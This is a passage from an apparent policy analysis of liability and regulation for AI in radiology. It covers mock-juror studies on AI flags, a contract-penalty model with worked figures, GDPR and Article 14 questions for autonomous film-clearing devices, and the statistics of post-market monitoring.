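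2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* reports that participants sided with the patient more often if the AI had found the abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed. If the AI had missed it too, the radiologist fared no better than one who had worked without AI. Participants sided with the patient less often when they learned what share of the AI's "normal" results and what share of its "abnormal" results are wrong.

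The log is therefore dangerous to a radiologist when it shows that they dismissed a correct flag. A radiologist who knows this may start accepting flags to be safe, and some patients would then have needless scans. The log neither harms nor helps the radiologist in the case of a wrong "normal" mark.

A follow-up in 2026 suggests that some records protect clinicians. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, nearly 300 mock jurors considered a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice than when the radiologist had read it once, with the AI's result already available. Michael Bernstein,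 one of the researchers, told AJMC (2026) that practices face a trade-off because reading scans twice takes longer.

The participants in both experiments were American volunteers responding to invented cases, and in Europe judges normally decide such claims. Neither experiment tested what happens when a patient's lawyer obtains a radiologist's poor score on seeded films, the record clinicians have most reason to fear. Legislators could keep individual test scores out of civil claims while leaving the record of the patient's own case available. American law already shields some of the material hospitals produce to improve safety.

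### Whether a financial promise could replace inspection

If inspectors cannot see whether oversight works, a supplier could perhaps prove that it does by promising to pay when it fails. Bauer models this idea using penalties agreed in a contract rather than fines from a regulator.

Let *v* be the customer's loss from an error. The customer can establish the failure with probability

θ = θ₀(1 − ξκ),

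where θ₀ is the basic chance of proving it, κ the share of errors common to the AI and whatever checks it, and ξ the extent to which both rely on the same underlying model. To make the customer whole on average, the supplier must promise at least *v*/θ. With θ₀ = 0.8 and ξκ = 0.25, θ is 0.6, and a loss of €100,000 calls for a promise of about €167,000. If courts enforce no more than the actual loss, no permitted promise is large enough.

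English courts may enforce more than the loss where a clause protects a legitimate interest. Bauer supposes that keeping people capable of oversight could be one, but that a court would recognise it only where such clauses really do separate capable suppliers from the rest. What the market expects courts to enforce then depends on itself:

m′ = 1 + λF(m).

Here *m* is the expected payment as a multiple of the loss, F(m) is the share of cases in which a promise of that size would work, and λ is the extra multiple that courts allow. With λ set at 3 for England, *m* settles at either 1 or 4, and the tipping point is 1.77. In one simulation, insurers withdraw so much cover that suppliers can credibly promise only 1.5 times the value at stake. After three periods, *m* is below the tipping point, and it falls to 1 even when insurers restore the cover.

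The mathematics is sound, and a computer has checked its core. But the numbers are calibrated rather than estimated, and Bauer knows of no court that has recognised the interest in question, so a legislator can't use the model to decide how large a fine should be. Bauer also runs a compliance firm, which the paper discloses. The model is still useful for showing how the difficulty of proving a claim affects liability. If only one missed tumour in five led to a successful claim, a hospital liable only for the loss itself would pay for a fifth of the harm. Better records would raise that share, which gives the hospital a financial reason not to keep them. Liability alone is therefore unlikely to produce the evidence it depends on, so the duty to keep records has to come from somewhere else.

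### Devices that work without a reader

Software that reports normal films by itself puts all three positions under strain, because it has no reviewer whose work anyone could examine.

On the flexible view, such a device can satisfy Article 14 if people monitor its results and can stop it, since the article requires measures that suit the system's autonomy. The GDPR may be stricter. If the automatic report counts as a decision about the patient, that decision is solely automated. The GDPR allows such decisions to be based on health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, with safeguards in either case. A treating doctor who weighs the report against the patient's symptoms might take the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but simply passing the report on might not be enough.

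If a rule on measured performance applied only where a person reviews the device's output, a manufacturer could avoid it by removing that person. A sensible rule would require at least as much evidence for removing the reviewer as for keeping one, including a comparison of how much the device's misses harm patients with and without a reviewer to catch them.

A single hospital also can't monitor the device effectively after sale. Suppose the device normally misses something significant in one of every 400 films it clears, and the rate then doubles. A hospital that re-read 1,200 cleared films a year would expect to find three misses before the change and six after it. If it raised the alarm at six or more, it would have a false alarm in about 8% of normal years and would still fail to detect the doubling about 45% of the time. If the software cleared 2,000 films a year at that hospital, re-reading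 1,200 of them would also use up most of the time saved.

Green's approach is most useful here. Somebody has to justify using the device without a human reader before it goes live, pool results from many hospitals, and have the authority to switch it off in all of them. The manufacturer has the data to pool the results but also an interest in favourable ones. A national authority or a screening programme would be a better choice, but European law does not yet require either to take on the job.
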